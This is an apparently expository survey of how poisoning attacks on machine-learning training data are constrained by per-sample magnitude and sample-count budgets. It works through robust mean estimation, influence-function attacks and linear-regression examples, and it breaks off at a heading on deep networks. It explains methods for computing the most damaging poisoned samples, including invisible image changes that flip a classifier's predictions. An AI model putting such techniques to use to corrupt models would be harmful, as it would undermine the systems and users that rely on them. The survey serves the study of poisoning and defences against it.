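# Magnitude and Volume Constraints on Training-Data Poisoning

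## Two ways to limit an attacker who poisons training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. To work out how much damage such an attack can do, researchers have to assume some limit on the attacker, usually one of two. A magnitude constraint limits how much each example may differ from its original. For instance, the attacker may retouch every photograph in a collection, but only invisibly. A volume constraint limits how many examples the attacker may change or add, such as allowing ten photographs to be swapped for anything at all.

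### The attacker's problem

A training set is a list of N examples, or samples. Each pairs an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, with a label y, such as "otter". A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the label; when the label is a number, a common choice is the squared error, (prediction − y)². Training adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to make the average loss over the training set small. The result is the trained model. Each sample influences the parameters, so an attacker who controls samples has some control over the model.

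NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly, as any attack during the training stage, so that its definition also takes in direct tampering with the model. Data poisoning is the part that works through the data, and it has three usual goals:

- An indiscriminate attack, or availability attack, lowers the model's accuracy across the board.
- A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance.
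- A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, for instance a small patch on an image.

Any of the three can also be clean-label, meaning every poisoned sample has a correct label. NIST considers this the realistic case when someone other than the attacker labels the data, as when anti-virus software labels files that strangers submit.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Magnitude and volume constraints belong to capability. On knowledge, worst-case studies tend to be generous and let the attacker see the clean data and the whole training procedure. The attacker then faces an optimisation problem: among all the data sets within reach, find the one whose trained model best serves the goal. Sosnin, Knapp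 and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write it in a form that covers all three goals:

max J(θ′) over all D′ in T(D), where θ′ = M(D′)

Here D is the clean training set and T(D) is the collection of data sets the attacker may turn it into. M is the training procedure, θ′ the parameters it produces from the poisoned set D′, and J the attacker's score, for example the number of errors on a test set. The constraint on the attacker appears only in T(D). The problem has two levels because the score of any candidate D′ depends on the outcome of a training run, so finding good attacks takes a lot of computation.

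If T(D) contained every possible data set, there would be little left to study. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker without limits who wanted one image misclassified would add that image to the training set with the wrong label. An attacker who can rewrite the whole set can teach the model anything that some data set could teach it. However, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) gives a condition for whether any data could produce a given set of parameters, and if the condition isn't met, no amount of poisoning will produce them.

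### Both constraints in one model

Write xᵢ for the original input of sample i and xᵢ′ for the input after the attack. The magnitude constraint requires

‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r for every i from 1 to N,

so each sample may move, but none by more than r. The volume constraint requires that D′ differ from D in at most k samples, and it does not ask how far those samples have moved.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size, so the meaning of r depends on which norm is used. Three are common. The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any one entry. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries that changed. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Shifting every number by 8 gives an ℓ∞ size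 of 8, an ℓ2 size of about 443 and an ℓ0 size of 3,072. Shifting a single number by 200 gives sizes of 200, 200 and 1, which is a larger change under ℓ∞ but a much smaller one under ℓ2 and ℓ0.

Changes to labels need their own cap, separate from the cap on changes to inputs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) defines a "bounded adversary" by five quantities: the number of samples it may alter, the largest change to each input, the largest change to each label, and the norm used to measure each of the two changes. If the label cap is zero, the attacker can only alter inputs, and if the input cap is zero, it can only flip labels. The paper's "unbounded adversary" is limited only by the number of samples it may add or remove.

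The 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues models the bounded and unbounded adversaries in nearly the same way. Each sample has a switch set to 0 or 1, and at most k switches can be 1. A sample whose switch is 0 stays unchanged. If the switch is 1, the bounded adversary can move the input anywhere in a box that extends r to each side of the original, while the unbounded adversary can place it anywhere in a fixed box that doesn't depend on the original. The pure magnitude and volume constraints are therefore extreme settings of one model with two caps, k and r. Setting k to N, the number of samples, leaves only the magnitude cap, and making r too large to bind leaves only the volume cap.

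Published attacks differ in which of these limits they obey. Research on "unlearnable examples", images altered so that a model learns little from them, typically limits only the magnitude of the changes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes the standard setting as perturbing the entire training set. Many attacks on image classifiers obey both limits. In one experiment, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of the training images and changed no pixel value by more than 8. The backdoor attack in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) also caps both the poisoned share and the change per pixel, although it relabels its samples too.

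### Adding, replacing and counting

A limit of "at most k samples" doesn't specify what the attacker may do with them. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguish attackers who replace samples, add them, remove them or flip their labels. Replacing samples destroys clean data, while adding them only dilutes it. Which of these attacks is plausible depends on how the data arrive. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) allow only additions, arguing that systems keep collecting new reviews and feedback, whereas an attacker would have to break into the system to change stored data.

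Papers can count the same attack differently. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats deleting k samples and inserting k new ones as equivalent to modifying k, so a replacement counts as one change. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) counts insertions and removals separately, so a replacement counts as two. A limit of ten changes therefore allows ten replacements under the first convention and five under the second.

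A volume limit can cap either the number of poisoned samples, k, or their share of the training set, π. The two caps are equivalent for a fixed training set but not for one that grows, since a hundred poisoned samples are 1% of ten thousand but 0.01% of a million. Gao and colleagues write the budget as a function of the training set's size, so one definition covers a fixed number, a fixed share and anything between.

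The share of poisoned data also depends on what it is divided by. When the attacker replaces k of N samples, the share is k/N. When the attacker adds k samples to N clean ones, the share of the training set is k/(N + k), but papers on added poison often divide by the clean data alone. The "30% poisoned data" that Steinhardt and colleagues add in some experiments is 23% of the training set. Lu and colleagues distinguish the two measures and note that some attacks work noticeably only when there is more poison than clean data, which is a share above 100% when divided by the clean data.

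### The allowed domain

In most studies, an attacker under a volume constraint also faces a limit on the size of each change, because a poisoned sample must stay within the allowed domain, the set of values a sample may take. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, no replacement can change any pixel by more than 1, so the volume constraint is the two-cap model with r = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

This hidden limit matters a great deal for linear regression. A sample's influence on a least-squares fit grows without bound as the sample moves outwards, so one sufficiently distant point can outweigh any amount of clean data. Lu and colleagues show that an attacker who can use unrestricted values can steer least squares to any chosen parameters with any poisoned share above zero. In logistic regression, a standard classifier, the attacker cannot reach some target parameters until the poisoned share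 passes a threshold, however extreme the poisoned points are. A cap on volume alone can therefore considerably limit attacks on logistic regression while giving least squares no protection.

Papers introduce the domain under different names. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, study a single added point and cap its ℓ2 length with an "energy constraint", which they impose "to make the problem meaningful". This cap limits the point's distance from zero, whereas a magnitude constraint limits the distance from an original sample, which an added point doesn't have. In the work of Steinhardt and colleagues, the defender sets the limit by discarding samples outside a "feasible set", for example those too far from the centre of their class. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) state that their arbitrary replacements must lie in a bounded domain, because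 otherwise the problem they want to solve would have no bound. Their 2024 guarantee against the unbounded adversary instead relies on clipping each sample's contribution to a training step, which caps the sample's influence but not its value.

### A total budget

A third form of limit caps the sum, or equivalently the average, of all changes and lets the attacker choose how to divide the total among samples. If the average change over 100 samples may be at most 0.1, the total may be at most 10, so the attacker can move every sample by 0.1, ten samples by 1, or one sample by 10.

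Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, define two versions of this budget. The weaker attacker faces a cap on the average straight-line distance that samples move. The stronger attacker faces a cap only on the average movement along each single direction, which in d dimensions can permit an average distance up to √d times as large. They also study an attacker who first moves samples within such a budget and then replaces a share of them.

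Statisticians express the same contrast through two distances between data distributions. Total variation distance corresponds to the share of samples that changed, and Wasserstein distance to the average distance they moved. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) uses total variation for data with a share of outliers and Wasserstein distance for data in which every sample is slightly corrupted. Neither distance bounds the other. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) notes that total variation can be tiny while the Wasserstein distance is infinite, and that the Wasserstein distance can be tiny while total variation is at its maximum of one. The first can happen when a very small share of samples is moved arbitrarily far, and the second when every sample is moved slightly.

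### Symbols

The literature uses the letter ε for both limits. One sentence in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) uses ε to bound first the average change and then the probability that a sample changed. Other letters also change meaning between papers. For example, α is the corrupted share in *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) but the strength of a backdoor trigger in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026).

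| Work | Size of change | Number or share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | ε, per sample | P, a number |
| Sosnin and colleagues (2026) | ε, per sample | n, a number |
| *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* | ε, per sample | ρ, a share |
| Pittas and Pensia | ρ, on average | ε, a share |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | feasible set | ε, relative to the clean data |
| Seddik and Seddik | α, trigger strength | π, a share of one class |

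From here on, r is the cap on the change to each sample, k is the number of poisoned samples, and N is the size of the training set before the attack. The poisoned share π is measured over the data on which the model finally trains. Seddik and Seddik define π as a share of one of two equally large classes, so their values must be halved to match the definition used here. The trigger strength α is the size of the change that a trigger makes to an input. It differs from r because r limits only changes to the training data, whereas the attacker must also apply the trigger to an input when the model is in use.

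### A data set of 100 points

A very small example makes the constraints easy to compare by hand. Take N = 100 points, with 50 at (1, 1) and 50 at (−1, −1). The first coordinate is the input x and the second is the label y, here a number. The model is a straight line through the origin, which predicts wx and has one parameter, the slope w. Least squares picks the slope that minimises the sum of the squared errors (yᵢ − wxᵢ)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

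w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

For each of the 100 points, xᵢyᵢ and xᵢ² both equal 1. Both sums are therefore 100, the slope is 1, and the line passes through every point.

Under a magnitude constraint on both coordinates, the attacker may move each point within a small region around its starting place, a square of side 2r in the ℓ∞ norm or a disc of radius r in the ℓ2 norm. Under a volume constraint with replacement, the attacker may move k of the 100 points anywhere in the allowed domain, and the rest stay fixed.

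## How far each constraint lets an attacker move an average

Estimating an average is the simplest learning problem, and finding the best attack on it takes little more than arithmetic. The training set is a list of readings, the model is a single number, and the attacker tries to push that number as far as possible from the true mean. These results matter for larger models too, because many training methods average over the data at every step. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists linear regression and gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, among the procedures that rely on mean estimation.

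### A thousand readings

Take N = 1,000 readings that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A defender could estimate the true mean from the mean of the readings, or from their median, the middle value in sorted order. The largest shift that an attacker can cause depends on both the constraint and the choice of estimate:

| What the attacker may do | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
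|---|---|---|
| Move every reading by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Replace 10 readings with anything | no limit | about 0.025 |
| Move 10 readings by up to 0.1 | 0.001 | about 0.025 |
| Move readings by 0.1 on average | 0.1 | about 0.72 |

Under the magnitude constraint, the attacker adds 0.1 to everything, and both estimates rise by 0.1.

Under the volume constraint, the mean offers no protection. It is the sum of the readings divided by 1,000, so moving one reading by a million shifts the mean by 1,000. The median depends only on the order of the readings. If the attacker replaces ten low readings with enormous ones, the median moves ten places up the sorted list, from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Each interval of length 0.1 there contains about 40 readings, so moving ten places raises the median by only 0.025.

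With both caps, the ten shifts add up to 1, and the mean moves by 0.001. But the median still moves by 0.025, because the attacker can pick ten readings just below the middle and raise them just above it. That changes the order as much as raising them without limit would.

In the last row, the attacker can divide a total budget of 100 freely among the readings. How the budget is divided doesn't affect how far the mean moves. To move the median, the attacker uses the budget to raise the roughly 265 readings between 0 and 0.72 to 0.72, after which half of the readings are at least that high. The median is therefore much safer than the mean against a few arbitrary readings, but much worse against an attacker who can concentrate a budget near the middle.

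The mean of 1,000 clean readings typically differs from the true mean by about 0.03 through chance. A shift of 0.025 is within that error, while a shift of 0.1 is roughly three times that error.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the worst case when an attacker may first move every reading by up to r and then replace a share π of them. The paper is about prediction intervals on data that have changed since training, but the formula holds for the median and every other percentile. The worst case is the percentile π higher up in the clean data, plus r. In the example this gives 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125. The proof uses the same method as above, shifting every reading up by r and then moving the slice of readings just below the percentile to just above it. An attacker who controls half of the readings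 can move the median without limit.

The example also shows which defences work against which attacker. Suppose the defender discards every reading further than 4 from zero, which would hardly ever remove a clean one. Ten planted readings must now stay within 4 of zero to have any effect, and even if they replace the ten lowest clean readings, the mean moves by less than 0.07. Discarding outliers, or giving them less weight, therefore keeps the damage slight when it would otherwise be unlimited. It does nothing against the uniform shift of 0.1, because that attack creates no outliers. The shifted readings look exactly like clean readings with a true mean of 0.1, and only outside information, such as a second instrument known to be accurate, could expose the attack.

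### Two distances between data sets

To extend this beyond one example, statisticians use the total variation and Wasserstein distances, which match a volume constraint and a total budget. The total variation distance is the smallest fraction of the clean readings that must be moved, however far, to turn them into the poisoned ones. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest distance they must be moved, averaged over all readings. A magnitude constraint corresponds to a stricter variant of the Wasserstein distance that considers only the longest single move, which Aolaritei and colleagues use for their r.

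*Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) calls volume corruption "global", because a corrupted reading can land anywhere, and Wasserstein corruption "local". *Robust Processing and Learning* calls these outliers and "full contamination", and presents them as the two common types across statistics, operations research and machine learning.

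The global kind has been studied for longer. Peter Huber introduced the standard model in 1964, whereas *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) credits work from 2022 with starting the study of robust estimation under Wasserstein contamination. In Huber's model, a share 1 − π of the data comes from the clean source and a share π from a source the attacker chooses. This attacker can only add readings and does not see the clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, compare it with two stronger attackers. A total variation attacker can also remove clean readings, still without seeing them. Under "strong contamination", the attacker inspects the whole sample before replacing any share π of it, which is the volume constraint with replacement.

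Both distances also apply to the populations that readings come from, where the two kinds of attack can look alike. Two bell curves whose centres are 0.1 apart overlap in 96% of their area, so their total variation distance is 0.04. An attacker who controls 4% of the population can therefore imitate a uniform shift of 0.1 by replacing readings on the left side of the curve with new ones on the right, and no reading in the result looks out of place.

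### Error that remains with unlimited data

Because of this imitation, more data cannot undo the damage. Suppose the attacker controls 1% of the population and the poisoned data follow a bell curve centred at 0.025. The attacker could have produced them from a clean curve centred at 0 or from one centred at 0.05. The poisoned data look the same in both cases, however much the defender collects, so the defender's estimate must be off by at least 0.025 in one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane make the argument for Huber's weaker attacker and find that the unavoidable error is still proportional to π. The median's worst-case error on bell-curve data is also about 0.025, so no other method could have a noticeably smaller worst-case error on such data.

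Real data rarely follow an exact bell curve, and the less the defender can assume about them, the more room the attacker has. Pittas and Pensia give the best achievable error against an attacker who first moves the readings by at most s on average and then replaces a share π of them:

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | First term at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction ("bounded covariance") | √π + s | 0.1 |
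| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moment | π^(3/4) + s | 0.03 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a bell curve's ("subgaussian") | π√log(1/π) + s | 0.02 |

The logarithm is natural. With a local shift of s = 0.1, the three totals are about 0.2, 0.13 and 0.12. These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the error grows with π and s but not its exact size. For the bell curve, for example, the rate is π, which gives 0.01, but the actual figure is 0.025.

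The first terms differ because each assumption sets a different limit on how far out poisoned readings can lie and still pass as genuine. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1, then 1% of the clean readings could lie at 10, since 0.01 × 10² = 1. A defender who sees 990 readings at 0 and ten at 10 cannot tell whether the ten are poison, in which case the true mean is 0, or genuine, in which case it is 0.1. The attacker can therefore gain 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is √π. A bound on the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, lowers that limit from 10 to about 3.2. With subgaussian tails, the most extreme 1% of readings begin only a little over two standard deviations out, and the gain falls to about 0.02. Under the weakest assumption, cutting the attacker's share π a hundredfold cuts the error only tenfold.

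*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* explains why the defender can achieve these rates. A population is resilient if deleting any share π of it changes its mean only slightly. If two populations are within total variation distance π, deleting a suitable share π from each leaves the same common core. If both are resilient, both means lie close to the core's mean, and therefore to each other. The defender can look for a resilient population near the poisoned data and report its mean. The true population is also resilient and near the poisoned data, so its mean must be close to the reported one.

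The second term, s, is easier to explain, since the mean cannot move further than the readings do on average. For this reason, *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* calls mean estimation trivial under Wasserstein corruption alone. No method can reduce the error below order s, because the attacker may move every reading by s in the same direction.

Sampling error is roughly √(d/N) in d dimensions, so in one dimension it falls from 0.03 at a thousand readings to 0.001 at a million. The terms for the two budgets don't contain N, so the error those budgets cause stays the same if 1% of the million readings are still poisoned and the average shift is still 0.1.

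In one dimension, the defender can reach the combined rate with a trimmed mean, which drops a few per cent of the readings at each end and averages the rest. The median does not reach it, because for small budgets its shift shrinks only with the square root of s. A budget of 0.001 still moves the median by about 0.07. Pittas and Pensia note that a multidimensional version of the trimmed mean also reaches the optimal rate, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

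### Finding outliers in many dimensions

A volume-limited attacker can hide poisoned points more easily in data with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions with variance 1 in each, a typical clean point lies about 100 from the mean (√d), because many small deviations add up. Poisoned points can lie at the same distance, but all in one direction. If they make up 1% of the data, they shift the mean by 1, although none of them is unusually far out. Diakonikolas and Kane show that obvious extensions of the median don't solve this. The median of each coordinate and the point with the smallest total distance to all the others can both have an error of order π√d. The Tukey median avoids this error for bell-curve data, but computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known or expected.

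Two groups of researchers found a way out in 2016. Poisoned points that pull the mean in one direction also raise the variance in that direction, in this example from 1 to about 100. Their algorithms exploit this. One common version, filtering, works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the data have the largest variance.
2. If that variance is about what clean data would have, stop and report the mean.
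3. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction, choosing them at random with the furthest the most likely to go, and start again.

The stopping rule is safe because, as Kamath explains in his survey, if a small share of the data is poisoned and the variance is not too large in any direction, the mean must be close to the true one. For normally distributed data, the remaining error from poisoning is of order π√log(1/π) regardless of the number of dimensions, and the running time is manageable. The proof requires the clean data to be "stable", meaning that deleting any small share of it does not greatly change the mean or the variance in any direction.

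### Why both kinds of corruption together looked hard

A local attacker can break that requirement. In the example with 1,000 readings, an average shift of 0.1 allows a total shift of 100, and the attacker can apply all of it to one reading. This moves the mean by only 0.1 but raises the variance from 1 to about 11, because 100 squared divided by 1,000 is 10. The effect grows with the number of readings. With a million readings, the total is 100,000, and applying it all to one reading adds 10,000 to the variance. Pittas and Pensia give a similar example in which two readings move in opposite directions, so the mean does not change.

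The plain mean handles local corruption but fails against a single outlier. Filtering algorithms handle outliers, but their guarantee assumes that the remaining readings have a small variance. Local corruption can break this assumption if the attacker may concentrate the budget on a few readings. A per-sample cap would prevent this, since with r = 0.1 each reading can add very little to the variance.

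Nietert and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm for the combination. Its error is of order √π + s under bounded covariance, which is optimal for such data. They left open whether an efficient method could reach roughly π + s for bell-curve data. They wrote that they "suspect" obstacles like those known for a related problem, in which the clean data are stable but vary by different amounts in different directions. At π = 0.01, the question was whether an efficient algorithm could reduce the first term from about 0.1 to the 0.02 or so that is possible in principle.

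Pittas and Pensia refuted the conjecture within months. They proved that the existing stability-based algorithms for the mean already reach the optimal rates in the table, up to constants and a small logarithmic factor in the sampling error, if the defender adjusts one parameter and π is small enough. The central idea is to treat the readings that moved furthest as outliers. A total budget of 100 can move at most ten readings by 10 or more. Together with the ten that the attacker may replace, this gives the algorithm 20 bad readings to tolerate instead of ten, which changes only the constants. Each of the other readings moved by less than 10, and their average shift is about 0.1, so their average squared shift is at most about 10 × 0.1 = 1. Their variance therefore stays bounded however large the data set is. Nietert and colleagues had implicitly used the same truncation, but it took a more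 careful calculation to show that the error grows only by order s and keeps its better dependence on π.

The refutation also covers the stronger of Pittas and Pensia's two local attackers, whose cap applies only to the average movement along each direction. Nietert and colleagues had considered only the weaker one. If the stronger attacker adds independent random noise of size 0.1 to each of 10,000 coordinates, every point moves by about 10, but the average movement along any one direction is at most about 0.1. The earlier guarantee would cover this attacker only with a budget √d (here 100) times as large, which would raise its local term from 0.1 to 10.

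Here all the points moved about equally far, so setting aside those that moved furthest doesn't work. For each direction, removing some small set of points keeps the variance low, but the set may differ between directions. Pittas and Pensia proved that a single small set works for all directions. The local term therefore stays at order 0.1, even though each point may have moved a hundred times that distance.

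## The best attack when samples may change only slightly

Every reading affects an average equally, so an attacker who wants to raise the average under a magnitude constraint raises every reading. A trained model's parameters, however, depend more on some samples than on others, and moving a sample in one direction may affect them far more than moving it equally far in another. If all the changes are small, the attacker can use calculus to estimate these effects and then derive the best attack under each constraint.

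### From a change in the data to a change in the model

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) derived how a small change to one training input affects the model's loss at a test point. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) use the same derivation for any smooth score that an attacker might want to raise. The effects of small changes to several samples add together, so the result extends to a whole training set.

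The starting point is a trained model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss. If the average loss is pictured as a landscape, θ is the bottom of a valley, where the ground is level. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and it records how sharply the ground curves upwards in each direction. The data constrain the parameters tightly in directions where the curvature is strong, but where it is weak, the valley floor is almost flat and a slight tilt moves the lowest point a long way.

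Now let the attacker move each input xᵢ by a small amount δᵢ.

1. At the old parameters θ, the ground is no longer level. Its slope is about (1/N) Σ Cᵢδᵢ. The table Cᵢ contains mixed second derivatives, which give the rate at which sample i tilts the ground along each parameter as each number in its input changes.
2. Retraining moves the parameters to the new lowest point, θ′. Over that distance the slope changes by about H(θ′ − θ), which has to cancel the tilt. Hence θ′ − θ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ Σ Cᵢδᵢ.
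3. The attacker's score J changes by its own gradient g, taken at θ, times the shift in the parameters. This gives

J(θ′) − J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ aᵢ · δᵢ, where aᵢ = −CᵢᵀH⁻¹g.

This first-order expansion keeps the terms proportional to the changes and drops those with squares or products of the changes, just as one can treat a short stretch of a curve as straight. The vector aᵢ is the sensitivity of sample i, with one entry for each number in the input. The dot means multiplying each entry by the matching change and adding the results. A positive entry means that raising that number helps the attacker.

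The factor H⁻¹ enlarges shifts in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and Koh and Liang found that their attacks tended to push samples in directions where the training data vary little. The product H⁻¹g is the same for every sample, so the attacker can compute it once and then score the whole training set without retraining the model for each candidate change.

### How the constraint shapes the attack

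The estimate has a separate term for each sample. If sample i may move by at most r, the attacker should choose the move δ of size r that maximizes aᵢ · δ, which adds r‖aᵢ‖\*/N to the score. Here ‖aᵢ‖\* is the dual norm of aᵢ, the largest value that aᵢ · δ can take when δ has size 1. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, it is the sum of the absolute entries of aᵢ, because the attacker can shift every entry of the sample by r, up where aᵢ is positive and down where it is negative.

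With a cap of r on each sample, the best attack therefore moves every sample by the full r, and the total gain is r/N times the sum of the dual norms. Other constraints lead to different attacks. As an example, suppose that ten of 100 samples have a dual norm of 10, the other 90 have a dual norm of 1, and r is 0.1. Each of the first three limits in the table is set so that moving every sample by r would use it up exactly, which makes the three comparable.

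| Limit | Best attack | First-order gain | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change at most r | Move every sample by r | r × mean dual norm | 0.19 |
| Average squared change at most r² | Move samples in proportion to their dual norms | r × root mean square of the dual norms | 0.33 |
| Average change at most r | Move only the most sensitive sample | r × largest dual norm | 1.0 |
| Each change at most r, in at most k = 10 samples | Move the k most sensitive samples by r | r/N × sum of the k largest dual norms | 0.10 |

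Under the squared budget, the ten sensitive samples move by 0.30 and the rest by 0.03. Squaring makes large moves use disproportionately more of the budget, so the attacker favours the sensitive samples without using the whole budget on one of them. A budget on the plain sum doesn't penalise large moves in this way, so the attacker uses all of it on a single sample, which moves by 10. The first-order estimate may be badly wrong for a move that large.

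Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved the general pattern for a closely related problem, in which an adversary shifts the data to raise a model's average loss. If the budget caps the average p-th power of the changes, the first-order gain is the q-th root of the average q-th power of the gradients' dual norms, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The squared budget is the case p = q = 2. Their theorem covers p strictly between 1 and infinity. The summed budget is the limit as p approaches 1, and the per-sample cap is the limit as p approaches infinity.

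The last row of the table combines the magnitude and volume constraints. If all samples are equally sensitive, the gain is proportional to r times k, so moving 100 samples by 0.01 gives the same gain as moving ten by 0.1. If sensitivity varies, the attacker changes the most sensitive samples first, and each further sample adds less to the gain. In the example, doubling r raises the gain from 0.10 to 0.20, while doubling k raises it only to 0.11.

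### The 100-point data set

In the data set of 50 points at (1, 1) and 50 at (−1, −1), the fitted line has slope 1. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the slope and may change only the x values. The loss is (y − wx)², so H is 2. The mixed derivative is 4wxᵢ − 2yᵢ, which is 2 for the points on the right and −2 for those on the left. With J = −w, the sensitivity is 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The attacker should therefore push every point outwards, and all points are equally sensitive in magnitude.

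| Attack | First-order prediction of the slope | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch every x by 10% | 0.9 | 110/121 = 0.909 |
| Stretch ten of the x values by 10% | 0.99 | 101/102.1 = 0.989 |

If the attacker may also change the labels, the sensitivity of each point on the right becomes (1, −1), since lowering y helps as much as raising x. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the dual norm of this sensitivity is 2, so the predicted slope for r = 0.1 is 0.8, while the actual slope is 0.9/1.1, or 0.818. Under an ℓ2 limit, the dual norm is √2 because the attacker must split one allowance between the two coordinates, and the best attack lowers the slope only to 0.868.

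### Why many dimensions help the attacker

The same sharing argument explains why invisible changes to images can have large effects. If the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image run from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255 (about 0.03) moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. Changing a single number all the way from 0 to 1 moves it a distance of only 1.

The direction of the change matters just as much. If every entry of the sensitivity vector has the same size c, a change that matches the sign of every entry gains 3,072 × 0.03c, because all the contributions add up. Random noise of the same strength moves the image equally far, but most of its contributions cancel, so its typical effect is √3072, or about 55, times smaller. Rosser and colleagues used equally strong random noise as a control, and their calculated changes raised the probability of the attacker's chosen class far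 more than the noise did.

Koh and Liang demonstrated the effect on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They took a pretrained network and retrained only its top layer on 1,800 images. Their attack moved each pixel value by a small step in the direction of the sign of its sensitivity, retrained the layer, and repeated this 100 times. The altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so storing it as an ordinary 8-bit file would have erased the changes. Before the attack, the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one training image, chosen separately for each test image, flipped 57% of these 591 predictions. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

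The training images moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class, measured in pixel values. The top layer still received a large change, because the features that the network computes from those pixels moved by about the typical distance. Changing some samples also had much more effect than changing others. The training image the model was least sure about showed both a dog and a fish, and an invisible change to it flipped the model's predictions for 16 out of 30 test photographs of one dog. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to become harder with more training data, in line with the factor 1/N in the estimate.

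### Exact results for linear regression

The first-order estimate becomes unreliable when changes are large. With a total budget of 10 for the 100-point data set, the estimate gives a slope of 0.9 however the attacker divides the budget, since all the points are equally sensitive. But if the attacker uses the whole budget to move one point from x = 1 to x = 11, the actual slope falls to 110/220, or 0.5. The estimate is wrong here because it leaves out the squared changes, which now have a larger effect than the terms it includes.

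For linear regression, the attacker can find the best attack without the expansion. Li and colleagues use an energy constraint, which caps the length of one added point at η, and found the exact point that most raises or lowers a chosen coefficient. The coefficient after the attack contains a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the new point. A change of variables turns the search into an eigenvalue problem whose matrix has exactly one negative eigenvalue. The lowest coefficient the attacker can reach is the original one plus η² times that eigenvalue.

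Setting η to √2 for the 100 points keeps the new point no further from the origin than the others. The formula then places it at about (1.30, −0.55), which lowers the slope to 0.976. This one point does more than twice the damage of stretching ten existing points by 10%, because it has no original position to stay near and can contradict the rest of the data.

Li and colleagues also tested their methods on 536 records of stock market returns, with seven international indexes as the inputs. Adding one point of length 1 brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. They had no closed formula for this more selective goal, so they used a numerical method, which found the best point in their experiments.

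They also studied an attacker who modifies the existing inputs under a cap on the summed squares of all the changes. Again, they had no formula for the best attack. They limited the table of changes to rank one, so every sample moves along the same direction by its own amount, and alternated between improving the direction and improving the amounts. They proved that this procedure leads to a critical point, where no small adjustment improves the attack to first order, but that point may not be the best attack overall.

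However, the damage has no limit once the attacker's budget passes an exact threshold. This threshold is the smallest singular value of the input table, which measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. In the 100-point data set this value is 10. A budget of 10, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, lets the attacker move every x from 1 or −1 almost to 0. At x = 0.01 and −0.01, the slope is 100, while the first-order prediction for the same move is 1.99.

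The most damaging change can also depend on how the defender solves the regression. *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Linear System Solvers from a Data Poisoning Perspective* (Liu, Carr and Sun, 2024) compared two attacks with a cap on the change to the whole input table. One directly maximised the error on test data. The other needed no labels and maximised the table's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The condition-number attack did more harm to direct solvers, which compute the answer in a fixed number of operations, while the test-error attack did more harm to iterative solvers, which improve a guess step by step. Both attacks also slowed most of the iterative solvers.

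### Where the estimate fails in deep networks

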